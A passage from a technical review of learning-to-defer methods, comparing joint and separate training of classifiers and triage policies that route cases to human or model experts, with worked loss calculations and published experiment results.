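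Suppose a set of posts all look the same to the system, but 40 percent have a true value of 1 and the rest have a true value of 0. The expert's squared error is 0.20 on each post, and the expert can take at most 40 percent of them. A model trained on all the posts outputs 0.4, so its squared error is 0.36 on the posts with a value of 1 and 0.16 on the others. Alternation therefore assigns the posts with a value of 1 to the expert and retrains the model on the rest until it outputs 0. The training loss falls to 0.40 · 0.20 = 0.08.

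On new posts, no policy can tell the two kinds apart, so the best option within the budget is to send a random 40 percent to the expert. The retrained model has an average squared error of 0.40 on these posts, so the system loss is 0.40 · 0.20 + 0.60 · 0.40 = 0.32. With the ordinary model, it would be 0.40 · 0.20 + 0.60 · 0.24 = 0.224.

Okati and colleagues say that their procedure converges to a local minimum of the training loss, but that loss, 0.08 in this case, is calculated using the label-based ranking. The problem disappears if x determines the true value, as it does in their simulation with 72 cases. Otherwise, a designer could fit a policy that uses only x in each round and choose the training cases with it, though this would take more computation.

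The algorithm also needs a good estimate of the expert's loss on each case. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the published code requires probabilities for the expert's answers, while many datasets contain only one answer per case.

### Letting the policy take fractional values

Alternation moves whole cases between the model and the expert. Wilder and colleagues make the change gradual by replacing the yes-or-no policy during training with a number q(x) between 0 and 1. A network produces q(x), and gradient descent can adjust it together with the model. The most direct loss of this kind for one case is

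q(x) · ℓ(h, y) + (1 − q(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + τ · q(x)

where τ is a price per referral, which takes the place of a budget. Training with this loss was often unstable. Wilder and colleagues suggest that the predictions and the policy can vary sharply from one region of the data to the next, so that the training signal keeps changing.

They instead take the loss of a blended answer:

ℓ(q(x) · h + (1 − q(x)) · m(x), y) + τ · q(x)

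In classification, m(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each label, and h is a list with a 1 for the expert's label and 0 for the others. The usual loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Suppose q is 0.5 and the expert is right. If the model's probability for the true label falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the direct loss (leaving out the price) rises from 2.30 to 3.45, but the blended loss rises only from 0.68 to 0.69. Training on the blended loss therefore does little to improve the model on this case.

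According to Wilder and colleagues, the loss depends only weakly on the model's answer when q is close to 1, which frees the model to focus on other cases. With the log loss, this is true only if the expert is right. If the expert is wrong, the blended answer gives the true label a probability of (1 − q) · m_y, where m_y is the model's probability for it, and the loss is

−log(1 − q) − log m_y

Because the second term does not contain q, the model trains with full weight on every case the expert gets wrong, including those the policy will send to the expert anyway.

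The main weakness of blending is that nobody gives the blended answer when the system is in use. Suppose the correct severity score for a post is 0.5, the expert says 0.2 and the model says 0.8. With q = 0.5 the blend is correct, but the squared error is 0.09 whether the expert or the model handles the post. By Jensen's inequality, the blended loss is never higher than the direct loss if ℓ is convex, so it tends to make a pair look better than it is. Replacing the experts' varied answers with their mean causes the same kind of error.

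Wilder and colleagues turn q into a decision by sending a case to the expert when q exceeds (1 − q) times the model's highest probability. This guarantees that the expert's label has the most weight in the blend. If q = 0.4 and the model's highest probability is 0.6, the product is 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, so the expert takes the case. If that probability is 0.9, the product is 0.54, so the model answers.

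Wilder and colleagues also train a more structured version with three networks. One predicts the true label from x, one predicts the expert's answer from x, and one predicts the true label from both x and the expert's answer. Together they estimate, before anyone consults the expert, how much the expert's answer would help. Ordinary training would fit each network to its own target, whereas joint training adjusts all three to lower the blended loss. It also recalibrates their probabilities at regular intervals so that the estimates stay meaningful.

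### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag add one output to an ordinary classifier. Besides a score for each label, the network produces a score for ⊥, the option of handing the case over. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers p that add up to 1, and the case goes to the expert when p_⊥ is the highest. For a training case with true label y and expert answer h, the loss is

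−log p_y(x) − 1[h = y] · log p_⊥(x)

The first term is the ordinary log loss, and the second applies only when the expert is right.

To see why this leads to the right policy, let η_y be the probability of label y given x, and let a be the probability that the expert is right. The average loss on cases with this x is

−Σ η_y · log p_y − a · log p_⊥

The weights in this sum add up to 1 + a, and the sum is lowest when each p is proportional to its weight:

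p_y = η_y / (1 + a) and p_⊥ = a / (1 + a)

The denominators are all equal, so p_⊥ is the highest exactly when a is larger than every η_y. The expert is then more likely to be right than the best possible classifier. This is the threshold rule of Theorem 3 for right-or-wrong losses without a budget. For example, if a post is a violation with probability 0.7 and the moderator is right with probability 0.8, the outputs are 0.39 for "violation", 0.17 for "harmless" and 0.44 for ⊥, so the moderator takes the post.

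A model and its triage policy can be trained together by minimising a surrogate loss that is *consistent*, meaning that the functions that minimise it, out of all possible functions, also minimise the system's error rate. This loss is also convex in the scores, and a designer can use it with almost any existing network by adding one output.

The outputs are less reliable as probabilities. Under the formulas above, the expert is right with probability a = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥), so an output of p_⊥ = 0.6 gives an impossible probability of 1.5. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces such estimates to the way earlier losses used the softmax. The version it proposes computes the label probabilities without ⊥ and keeps the estimate of the expert's accuracy between 0 and 1.

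In their simulation, Mozannar and Sontag multiplied the first term by a weight α on cases that the expert gets right. The consistency result covers α = 1, but α = 0 did best in the simulation, although it can produce the wrong policy. Suppose the best label is right with probability 0.9 and the expert with probability 0.5, independently. With α = 0, only the cases that the expert gets wrong count towards the label's weight, which falls to 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. That is less than the weight of 0.5 on ⊥, so the case goes to the expert, who is much less likely to be right. Resetting the threshold on validation data can correct some of these errors.

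### Losses that make the classifier underfit

A classifier *underfits* when it performs badly even on its training data. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that the extra-class loss causes underfitting when each referral has a fixed price τ. With the price included, a common form of the loss is

−log p_y − τ · Σ log p_k − 1[h = y] · log p_⊥

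where the sum runs over all K labels. The middle term rewards the classifier for giving some probability to every label, including the wrong ones. Machine-learning researchers call this *label smoothing*, and a little of it is often harmless.

With many labels it becomes severe. On cases that the expert always gets wrong, the best output for label y is

p_y = (η_y + τ) / (1 + Kτ)

Suppose one of 100 labels has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.4. Without a penalty for deferring to the expert, the gap between them is 0.2. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the outputs are 0.064 and 0.045, a gap of only 0.018. The better label still has the higher output, so the loss remains consistent, but a classifier that learns from limited data can easily swap two labels with such similar targets. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small image network with a larger one as its expert, the small network's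 accuracy on its training data fell as they raised the penalty. The exact loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed has no smoothing on cases that the expert gets right, but a classifier trained with it still underfits on the others.

Narasimhan and colleagues propose leaving the price of a referral, τ, out of the classifier's training. In one version, the network learns the label probabilities and the expert's error rate, and the policy refers a case when the model's expected error is at least the expert's plus τ. In the other, they train with the extra-class loss at τ = 0, freeze the label scores and retrain only the score for ⊥, the referral class. Both prevent the price from distorting the classifier, and the first also lets a team change the price without retraining. However, the classifier can't adapt to the price either, so its label scores stay the same even if referrals become so expensive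 that the model must handle many more cases.

With several experts, underfitting can occur even when referrals are free. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, study the natural extension of the loss, which has one extra output for each expert. If expert j is right with probability a_j, the best output for label y is

p_y = η_y / (1 + Σ a_j)

The denominator grows with every expert. If a label has a probability of 0.9 and a competitor has 0.1, the outputs are 0.50 and 0.06 with one expert who is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.10 and 0.01 with ten such experts. Liu and colleagues showed the effect on a large image collection by adding simulated experts in different dog breeds. Each new expert increased what the group could recognise, but the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell.

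Their remedy is to count only one expert per training case, the one with the highest score among those who were right on that case. This keeps the loss continuous and the denominator at 2 or less. If they chose the highest-scoring expert overall, the loss would jump whenever the top score shifted from an expert who was right to one who was wrong.

### Separate outputs for labels and experts

Counting only one expert per case creates a different problem, described in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026). All the outputs share one softmax, so raising the chosen expert's output lowers the others, even for experts who were also right. An expert with a small early lead can therefore keep being chosen on cases that several experts get right. A rare specialist's output may never recover, even though the specialist is also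 right on cases where nobody else is.

Montreuil and colleagues remove the competition altogether. One softmax covers only the labels, and each expert has a separate output u_j between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the expert is right. With J experts, the loss is

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ [t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j)]

where t_j is 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the total weight on the experts. The case goes to the expert with the highest u_j if that is higher than every label's probability.

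They prove that the best outputs over all functions are exactly p_y = η_y and u_j = a_j, so extra experts no longer flatten the label probabilities. Their Theorem 10 also turns errors in training into errors in use. If the surrogate loss exceeds its lowest possible value by ε, the system's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most

max{√2, √(2J/λ)} · √ε

For example, with one expert and λ = 1, an excess loss of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best. Guaranteeing a rate within 5 percentage points requires a quarter of that excess loss, or 0.00125.

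In this method, the expert's answers no longer affect the gradient of the label scores, which is the same on each case as in ordinary training. Cases that the expert handles perfectly therefore get as much weight as cases that only the model can handle. If the two parts use the same internal features, the expert's answers can still affect the classifier through those features. If they use different networks, Montreuil and colleagues show that training the two parts one after the other has the same best solutions, so the method amounts to separate training. It fixes underfitting, but it doesn't let a model with limited capacity specialise in the cases that only it can handle.

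### Why consistency says little about a limited model

Consistency guarantees that joint training finds the best pair of model and triage policy only when training can choose from all possible functions. The best of those functions gives the most probable label on every case, and when it is available, training the model alone does no worse. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that fitting a classifier first, then comparing its confidence with the expert's, is also consistent, so consistency is not a reason to prefer joint training.

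When the model class is limited, minimising a consistent loss can select the wrong pair of classifier and triage policy. In the example with four clusters of posts, the best pair uses a classifier that mislabels cluster 1, where the expert is always right. Suppose this classifier gives the true label of a post in cluster 1 a probability of 0.01, and ⊥ a probability of 0.98. The system defers the post to the expert, who labels it correctly, but the extra-class loss is still −log 0.01 − log 0.98 = 4.63. Almost all of this loss comes from the classifier's unused answer, so training pushes the classifier to fit cases that it will never have to answer.

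Mozannar and colleagues propose a surrogate without this penalty:

−2 · log(p_y(x) + 1[h = y] · p_⊥(x))

If the expert is right, the loss is low when either the true label or ⊥ has a high probability. For the post above, it is 0.02. Apart from the factor of 2, this loss is the blended log loss of Wilder and colleagues with p_⊥ in place of q and no penalty for consulting the expert.

This loss is *realizable-consistent*, which means that if the class contains a pair with no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The proof requires that multiplying all of a pair's scores by any constant gives another pair in the class, as it does with linear scores and many neural networks. As the scores of a pair with no errors are multiplied by larger and larger constants, the probability of the right choice on each case approaches 1, so the loss approaches zero. The loss is never lower than the error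 rate, so any pair that brings it to zero makes no errors.

The guarantee no longer holds if even the best pair of model and triage policy makes some errors, as it nearly always does with fallible experts and noisy labels. Mozannar and colleagues also could not establish whether the loss is consistent in the ordinary sense, and left open whether any loss could have both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that a specific surrogate loss has both.

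A classifier trained this way can be very inaccurate on the expert's cases. Mozannar and colleagues therefore offer a version that adds some ordinary log loss on all cases. The added term also lets the classifier learn from the expert's cases, which helps when data are scarce, but it removes the guarantee.

### Exact solutions and their limits

A realizable-consistent loss has the right minimum, but gradient descent may not reach it because the loss is not convex. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for linear models. Even when some linear classifier and linear policy together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate clearly below 50 percent, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without an expert, a linear classifier that makes no errors is easy to find when one exists.

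The proof uses an expert who calls every post harmless. Suppose that a post is a violation exactly when it lies on the positive side of two linear boundaries. A policy and a classifier can then handle every post correctly. The policy sends posts on the negative side of the second boundary to the expert, who correctly calls them harmless, and the classifier applies the first boundary to the rest. A fast way to find good pairs of classifiers and policies would therefore also be a fast way to learn rules made of two linear boundaries. Computer scientists already knew that learning such rules is hard, even if the goal is only to do slightly better than guessing.

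Fast algorithms can minimise convex functions, so a convex surrogate that always led to a perfect linear pair would contradict the hardness result. The convex loss of Mozannar and Sontag therefore cannot have this property. The difficulty comes from restricting the models to linear ones. Charusaie and Samadi stress that their hardness result for budgets is different, because it comes from the distribution of the cases and holds even with no limit on the models.

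For smaller problems, Mozannar and colleagues find the best linear pair on the training data exactly, using a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case i, the variable r_i is 1 if the case goes to the expert, and t_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier adds (1 − r_i) · t_i to the error count, but a linear program cannot contain a product of two unknowns. Because both variables are 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of t_i − r_i and 0. The program can therefore represent it with a third variable that must be at least t_i − r_i and at least 0.

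Other constraints make each r_i depend on which side of a linear boundary x_i lies, so the policy cannot use the true labels to choose cases, although it can during alternation. A budget requires only one more constraint, that the average of the r_i is at most b. The method also assumes that no training case lies too close to either boundary.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend the exact method when data are limited and linear models are suitable, for example when a linear classifier uses features from a large pretrained network. They warn that it can overfit without careful regularisation, which penalises large weights. Its running time is the main obstacle to wider use. The method needs two yes-or-no variables for each training post, so a training set of 25,000 posts needs 50,000. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

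## Does training for triage beat separate training in experiments?

Joint training often beats separate training when the model is small, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak. On galaxy photographs, joint training cut the loss of the simplest networks by 39 percent on average. On breast-cancer slides, the average gain with the largest network was close to zero. In a 2026 comparison, training the model and the policy at the same time gave almost the same accuracy as training them one after the other.

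To measure the effect of joint training, an experiment has to pair the separately trained model with a triage policy as good as the joint method's. Many published comparisons do not, so a joint method may win because it chooses the expert's cases better, even if its model is no better suited to the expert.

### The first tests on real data

In 2021, Okati and colleagues tested their alternating algorithm on their 24,783 tweets and on 10,000 photographs from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. Each photograph has labels from at least 30 people. As with the tweets, these labels supply both the true value and the expert's answer.

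The experiments compared the joint method with four alternatives. Three of them differ in how they choose the expert's cases as well as in how they train the model. One of these always sends the expert as many cases as the budget allows, even cases where people do worse than the model. The fourth is the most informative because it comes closest to changing only how the model is trained. It trains a model on every case, then fits a triage policy to it with the same network design and procedure as the joint method.

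On each dataset, the joint method achieved the single lowest error rate across all methods and budgets, at b = 0.8 for the tweets and b = 0.6 for the galaxies. Okati and colleagues show the error rates only as curves and do not state how large the gains were. Another method could still have a lower error rate at other budgets, so this result is weak evidence about which method would work best for a platform that can review only a tenth of its posts.

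At b = 0.8, people may handle up to four tweets in five. With no limit on their share, the fitted policy sent them almost every tweet, which Okati and colleagues take to suggest that people were more accurate than the model on all kinds of tweets. A team with enough reviewers to handle that share would have little use for a model. The galaxy result is more relevant to triage because the policy kept some cases for the model even when it could have sent them all to people.

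Okati and colleagues also tracked the model's loss on individual cases during training. Early on, the loss was similar across cases. Later it was low on the cases the model kept and high on the rest, as in their experiment with artificial data. Part of this contrast is automatic, because the algorithm keeps the cases on which the model's loss is lowest relative to the expert's.

In 2020, Wilder and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by training the same networks either separately or jointly. They measured the error rate plus a penalty for each question to a person. For Galaxy Zoo, they used 10,000 training images and 4,000 test images in five classes. They took one volunteer's answer as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the true label.

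Their second task was to detect the spread of breast cancer in 127 images of lymph-node tissue. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the true diagnoses, and a panel working under realistic time pressure supplied the human answers. A large image network first turned each image into a few features, such as the size of the largest suspicious region. The models compared were small networks that used only these features.

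The table gives the percentage by which joint training lowered the loss for the three-network method that estimates the value of asking a person. Each entry is the average over prices from 0 to 0.2, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Task | Network | Equal error costs | Missed cancers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | one layer | 38.9 (21.8 to 73.3) | – |
| Galaxies | two layers, 50 units | 9.0 (2.1 to 14.0) | – |
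| Galaxies | two layers, 100 units | 8.9 (−1.1 to 13.5) | – |
| Cancer | one layer | 4.5 (−3.1 to 10.4) | 5.1 (−1.3 to 15.2) |
| Cancer | two layers, 20 units | 1.8 (0.3 to 2.7) | 1.9 (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| Cancer | two layers, 50 units | 0.03 (0 to 2.3) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

The gains from joint training shrink as the networks grow, as the capacity argument predicts. Wilder and colleagues write that joint training always matched or beat separate training, but in five of the nine settings it did worse for at least one value of the penalty for consulting the expert.

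Their simpler method, which blends the human's and the model's answers, had mixed results. On the cancer slides, joint training lowered its loss by up to 15 percent with 20 units and made no difference with 50. On the galaxies, the gain was 10 to 15 percent with one layer and 29 percent with two, although it was expected to shrink with the larger model.

The evidence on unequal error costs is also weak for the three-network method. Doubling the cost of a missed cancer raised the average gain with every network, but the change was clear only with the largest network. With 127 slides, one slide changes the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. The largest differences for this method, which came with unequal costs or a smaller network, reached only p < 0.15, so chance could explain them. The differences for the blending method were statistically significant, as were all those on Galaxy Zoo.

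Wilder and colleagues' selection procedure may favour joint training. They trained several joint models with different weights on the penalty for asking the expert, and for each penalty reported the model with the lowest loss. They do not describe a similar choice for the separately trained models. If they chose using the test data, some of the smaller gains could come from picking the best of several tries.

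The pattern of errors suggests that the models specialised. Two image features were enough to identify a group that contained only 10 percent of the slides but about 68 percent of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained model was wrong on 29 percent of that group. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors than the separately trained model on slides where the pathologists were almost always right. The group contained about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there amounts to about four slides. Joint training reduced the total loss by 2 percent.

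In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues ran the algorithm of Okati and colleagues and five other earlier methods with the same learning rate and number of training rounds. Two of the six train the classifier separately. In one simulation, the best possible error rate was 7.5 percent. Their exact method for linear models reached 11.2 percent, and their new surrogate loss reached 17.8 percent. The best of the six earlier methods, which also trains jointly, reached 21.4 percent. Joint training can help a lot when the model is limited and the training method finds a good pair of classifier and triage rule.

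Mozannar and colleagues generated those data from a linear classifier and a linear policy, which suits their methods. They describe the new loss only as competitive with the best earlier method on each of the real datasets, which covered images, tweets, criminal records and chest X-rays. Most of these tests used pretrained networks, so the models may have had less need to specialise.

### When a person decides whether to accept the advice

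A triage policy assigns each case before anyone answers it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, instead study a model that advises a person on every case. The person sees the model's answer and its confidence p, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone.

A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving a case costs a further λ in time and effort, and the person is right with the same probability, a, on every case. If p is the true chance that the model is right, accepting its answer is worth on average

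p − (1 − p) · β = (1 + β) · p − β

and solving the case is worth

a − (1 − a) · β − λ = (1 + β) · a − β − λ

The person should accept when the first value is at least as high as the second. Adding β to both and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiments, a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the person never errs, but their effort cancels half the value of a right answer. The threshold is 0.75, and each case the person solves is worth 0.5. Below the threshold, the model's answers have no effect. A model can therefore trade accuracy there for higher accuracy above the threshold, or for clearing the threshold more often.

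Bansal and colleagues trained linear classifiers and small neural networks to maximise the team's expected utility. They started from models trained in the ordinary way, because the new loss is flat where a model is unsure. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering German loans, credit risk (Fico), reoffending and deaths in hospital (MIMIC), and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows the change from ordinary training. Realised utility is the utility that the team's decisions actually produced.

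| Data | Linear: expected | Linear: realised | Network: expected | Network: realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 0 | −0.019 | −0.027 | −0.056 |
| Fico | +0.013 | −0.075 | +0.028 | −0.074 |
| Reoffending | +0.015 | −0.020 | +0.033 | −0.021 |
| MIMIC | +0.066 | −0.035 | +0.049 | −0.029 |
| Moons (artificial) | +0.079 | −0.006 | +0.049 | +0.006 |
| Scenario1 (artificial) | +0.102 | +0.061 | +0.080 | +0.057 |

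Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, but realised utility fell on all four real datasets with both kinds of model. The clear gains came on Scenario1, a dataset Bansal and colleagues built to illustrate their argument. Their text gives the linear model's expected gain there as 0.082, but their tables give 0.102, the figure above.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a general difficulty in machine learning, where improving one measure can worsen another. The formula for expected utility may be a more specific cause. When the person accepts an answer, the realised utility is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, but the expected utility is 2q − 1, where q is the probability the model gave to the true label.

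Suppose the model is right on 80 percent of a group of yes-or-no cases. If it reports a confidence of 0.80, the expected utility is 0.8 · 0.6 − 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.36. If it reports 0.99, the expected utility is 0.8 · 0.98 − 0.2 · 0.98 = 0.588. The person accepts the answers either way, so the realised utility is still 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training can therefore raise expected utility just by making the model overconfident, even though Bansal and colleagues describe this measure as an incentive for calibrated confidence.

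The measure can also favour sending the person cases that the model should handle. The honest model's expected utility of 0.36 is below the 0.5 from having the person solve the case, so training can raise expected utility by lowering the model's confidence, even though accepting its answers would give 0.6. This may explain the results for Fico and reoffending, where both utilities end at exactly 0.5 with either kind of model. On Fico, training had given the linear model low confidence in every case. The original Fico model made the team better off than a person alone, with a realised utility of 0.575 compared with 0.5. Bansal and colleagues suggest the opposite because its expected utility was 0.487.

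A better training loss might not have helped much on these data. Bansal and colleagues also cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest realised utility. On new cases, this classifier beat ordinary training by 0.005 on MIMIC and 0.007 on reoffending, but it overfitted and did worse on the other two real datasets. It beat ordinary training by 0.068 on Scenario1.

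All of these tests used a simulated person, who is assumed to trust the model's confidence completely and always apply the threshold. The results would therefore not carry over directly to real users who distrust a model or accept its advice out of habit.

### One stage or two

More recent papers often cover both ways of training without comparing them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), for example, tests its one-stage method only against other one-stage methods, with two experts, and its two-stage method only against other two-stage methods, with three experts.

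Montreuil and colleagues compared the two schedules directly in 2026, using their loss with separate outputs for labels and experts. The task was to classify images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Eight simulated experts were each right 90 percent of the time on two to four classes and 10 percent on the others. They built larger panels of 16 and 32 by copying these eight. The table gives accuracy in percent for each panel size, averaged over four runs.

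| Training | Whole system | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, shared network | 95.9 / 95.9 / 95.9 | 92.0 / 91.9 / 91.6 |
| One stage, two networks | 95.5 / 95.5 / 95.6 | 91.1 / 91.3 / 91.4 |
| Two stages, two networks | 95.5 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 91.3 / 91.2 / 91.2 |
| Two stages, older policy loss | 90.4 / 91.1 / 91.2 | 91.3 / 91.2 / 91.2 |

With two networks, the schedule changes the system's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. This fits the theory, because with this loss both schedules amount to separate training. The comparison therefore does not test a model that specialises.

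The comparison using the shared network is more interesting because the experts' answers can influence the classifier. The shared network raised the system's accuracy by about 0.4 points over two-stage training, but the classifier's accuracy on its own also rose, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. A classifier that sacrificed accuracy on the experts' cases should have become less accurate on its own, so specialisation does not explain this gain.

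Montreuil and colleagues suggest that the experts' answers helped the network learn better features. Another possible explanation is that the classifier in the shared system had a larger network. To keep the total number of parameters equal, the researchers made each of the two separate networks narrower than the shared one.

The choice of policy loss mattered far more than the schedule. The last two rows of the table use the same frozen classifiers, but the newer loss made the system 4.3 to 5.2 points more accurate. With the older loss, the system did slightly worse than its classifier would have done without experts. If an experiment had used the newer loss for joint training and the older one for separate training, the large gain from the loss would have looked like a benefit of joint training.

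The older joint methods did not beat good separate training here either. The extra-class loss of Mozannar and Sontag reached at most 93.5, 93.0 and 93.1 percent for the three panels, at least two percentage points below the two-stage system. Montreuil and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, so the older losses might do better with settings chosen for them.

They also tested on real human answers from CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people labeled. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained network. With the features frozen, the new loss again amounts to separate training. A linear layer on frozen features is also a limited model, the kind that joint training should help.

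It did not help here. The new loss gave an average accuracy of about 96.0 percent with 5, 10 or 20 human answers per image, while five joint losses gave between 94.8 and 95.9 percent. The smallest gap was 0.15 points, well within the variation between random draws of the human answers. The classifier alone was right on 89 percent of the images and people alone on about 95 percent, so no method had much room to improve on the people.

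Some joint losses produced a classifier that was almost useless on its own. With one of these losses, the classifier's accuracy fell below 1 percent in at least one run, while the whole system's accuracy averaged about 95 percent.

In a third test, the experts were five other models, and the task was to predict forest type from terrain and soil data. An ordinary classifier that never deferred was right on 92.9 percent of cases. Every older joint method did worse, at 87.7 to 90.8 percent. The system trained with the new loss reached 93.4 percent, but its classifier would have reached 94.1 percent alone, so its deferral policy also lowered accuracy.

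The five experts had learned from the same training data. They were probably more accurate on that data than on new cases, which would lead any policy fitted to it to defer too often. Teams that use models as experts can avoid this by fitting the policy to cases the experts have not seen.

### A model with lower overall accuracy in a busy hospital

One model can suit a team better than another even if nobody trained it for the team. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) compare two models that predict whether a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within the next eight hours. One is a commercial model from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. The other is an XGBoost model, a set of decision trees, which they trained on records from the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals.

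They first rate each model by its AUC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who does not. The Epic model has an AUC of 0.826 and the XGBoost model 0.806, so a hospital choosing by AUC would pick the Epic model.

Chan and colleagues then simulated shifts in which a physician assistant is responsible for 200 patients but can check only some of them. An alert raises the chance that a patient comes up for a check from 10 to 60 percent. If more patients come up than the assistant can check, the simulation picks among them at random. Each model used the alert threshold that worked best for it.

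When the assistant could check 10 to 30 patients, the XGBoost model led to timely checks for 13.1 percent more patients with sepsis on average, and up to 22.8 percent more. AUC counts the order of all patients equally, including those in the middle and at the bottom of the list. But with so few checks available, the alerts cover only patients near the top, where the XGBoost model found more of the true cases.

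The arrangement differs from triage as defined by the system loss, because the staff check the patients the model flags instead of taking over cases from it. But it supports the same practical advice, to judge a model by the whole system's results at the team's actual capacity.

The study by Chan and colleagues is weaker evidence for joint training because they fitted the XGBoost model in the ordinary way and took the probabilities of a check from a clinical colleague's judgment. The alert threshold also mattered more than the choice of model. Fixed thresholds like those hospitals commonly use lost up to 40 percent of the benefit of the best threshold.

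### Where the experts' answers come from

Many of these experiments use simulated experts, who are often very good at some classes and very bad at others. A policy can easily learn which cases to send to such an expert, and the model can safely ignore the classes that the expert always gets right. Real moderators are likely to differ from the model in less regular ways, so the model would gain less from specialising.

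Using real people's answers can cause a different problem if the same answers also determine the true labels, as with the tweets of Okati and colleagues. Suppose three moderators judge whether a post is a violation, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

All three moderators agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52 percent of posts, and on the rest two of the three match the majority label. An answer drawn at random from the three therefore matches the label with probability 0.52 + 0.48 · 2/3 = 0.84, so a moderator who is right 80 percent of the time appears to be right 84 percent of the time. An equally accurate fourth moderator, whose answer did not count towards the label, would match it only 0.8 · 0.896 + 0.2 · 0.104 = 74 percent of the time.

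The overlap makes the expert look better than a new moderator would, so a policy fitted to such data will send the expert too many cases under either kind of training. The Galaxy Zoo results are much less affected because each galaxy has 30 or more labels, so a single answer has little influence on the majority.

A second problem, which more labels do not solve, is that when the majority label counts as the truth, the data contain no cases on which most people are wrong. A model therefore gets no credit for correcting a common human mistake, such as missing a coded insult. The cancer slides avoid both problems because the true diagnosis came from a different pathologist, but there are only 127 slides.

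Larger datasets with separate human answers are scarce. Three of the real datasets in the benchmark of Mozannar and colleagues have such answers, for about 10,000, 1,200 and 1,000 cases. Okati and colleagues chose their two datasets because they found few others with several human answers per case and a fairly large number of cases. As a result, studies reuse the same data. Both early studies used Galaxy Zoo, and the benchmark used the same tweets as Okati and colleagues. Agreement among several papers may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

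All of these studies also use recorded or simulated answers. None tested a jointly trained model and a separately trained one with real reviewers, whose accuracy might change once they received only the cases the policy sent them. Okati and colleagues recommend such experiments.

### Large pretrained models

The classifiers in these comparisons are mostly small networks, or small layers on top of frozen ones. Teams that use large models often start with a finished model that they cannot or do not want to retrain. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers developed two-stage methods. For the same reason, few experiments with large models include joint training.

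The closest comparisons come from cascades, in which a small model hands some cases to a larger one. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the small model so that its confidence better indicates when it should hand over a case. When the small model answers a training example correctly, the loss raises the probability of that answer. When it answers wrongly, the loss pushes the probabilities of all possible answers towards being equal. The trained model then hands over its low-confidence cases.

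Rabanser and colleagues measure how close a system comes to the ideal of handing over only the cases the small model would get wrong. They report that fine-tuning improved on an untuned language model by factors of 7 and 10 on two sets of school science questions. The factors were smaller on two image collections. These factors do not translate directly into accuracy. If the untuned model's confidence was barely better than chance at picking out its errors, even a modest improvement would produce a large factor.

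The method also improves the policy more than it specialises the model. It does not account for which questions the larger model is good at. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model makes every mistake the larger one does, so handing over a case can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. This assumption does not suit a human expert, who may be worse than the model on many cases. Their baseline also had no extra training, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the new loss from that of further fine-tuning.

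*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* comes closer to joint training because its loss depends on what the larger model gets right. But the stated benefit is that the small model becomes more accurate overall and more reliable in its confidence. As with the shared network of Montreuil and colleagues, a small model that improves even when working alone is not giving up accuracy on the expert's cases to do better on the rest. A clearer test would fine-tune a second copy of the small model on the same data for the same time, but without information about the larger model, and then fit an equally good policy to each copy.

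## What must be refitted when the model or the expert changes?

After a model update, a team can often refit only the triage policy, using expert answers it already has. If the expert changes, the team needs new answers from that expert, and a running system collects those only on the cases it hands over. Either change can require a new policy because both can alter the loss difference Δ_m(x), the model's expected loss on a case minus the expert's. With no budget limit, the optimal policy changes only where this difference changes sign.

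Suppose a team in the three-group example uses the model c = 2/3 and sends group A to the expert. If the team switches to c = 0.5, the difference changes on every group, but A is still the only group where the expert does better. If it switches to c = 1, the difference on B rises from −0.03 to +0.19, so B should go to the expert too.

### Three responses to a new model

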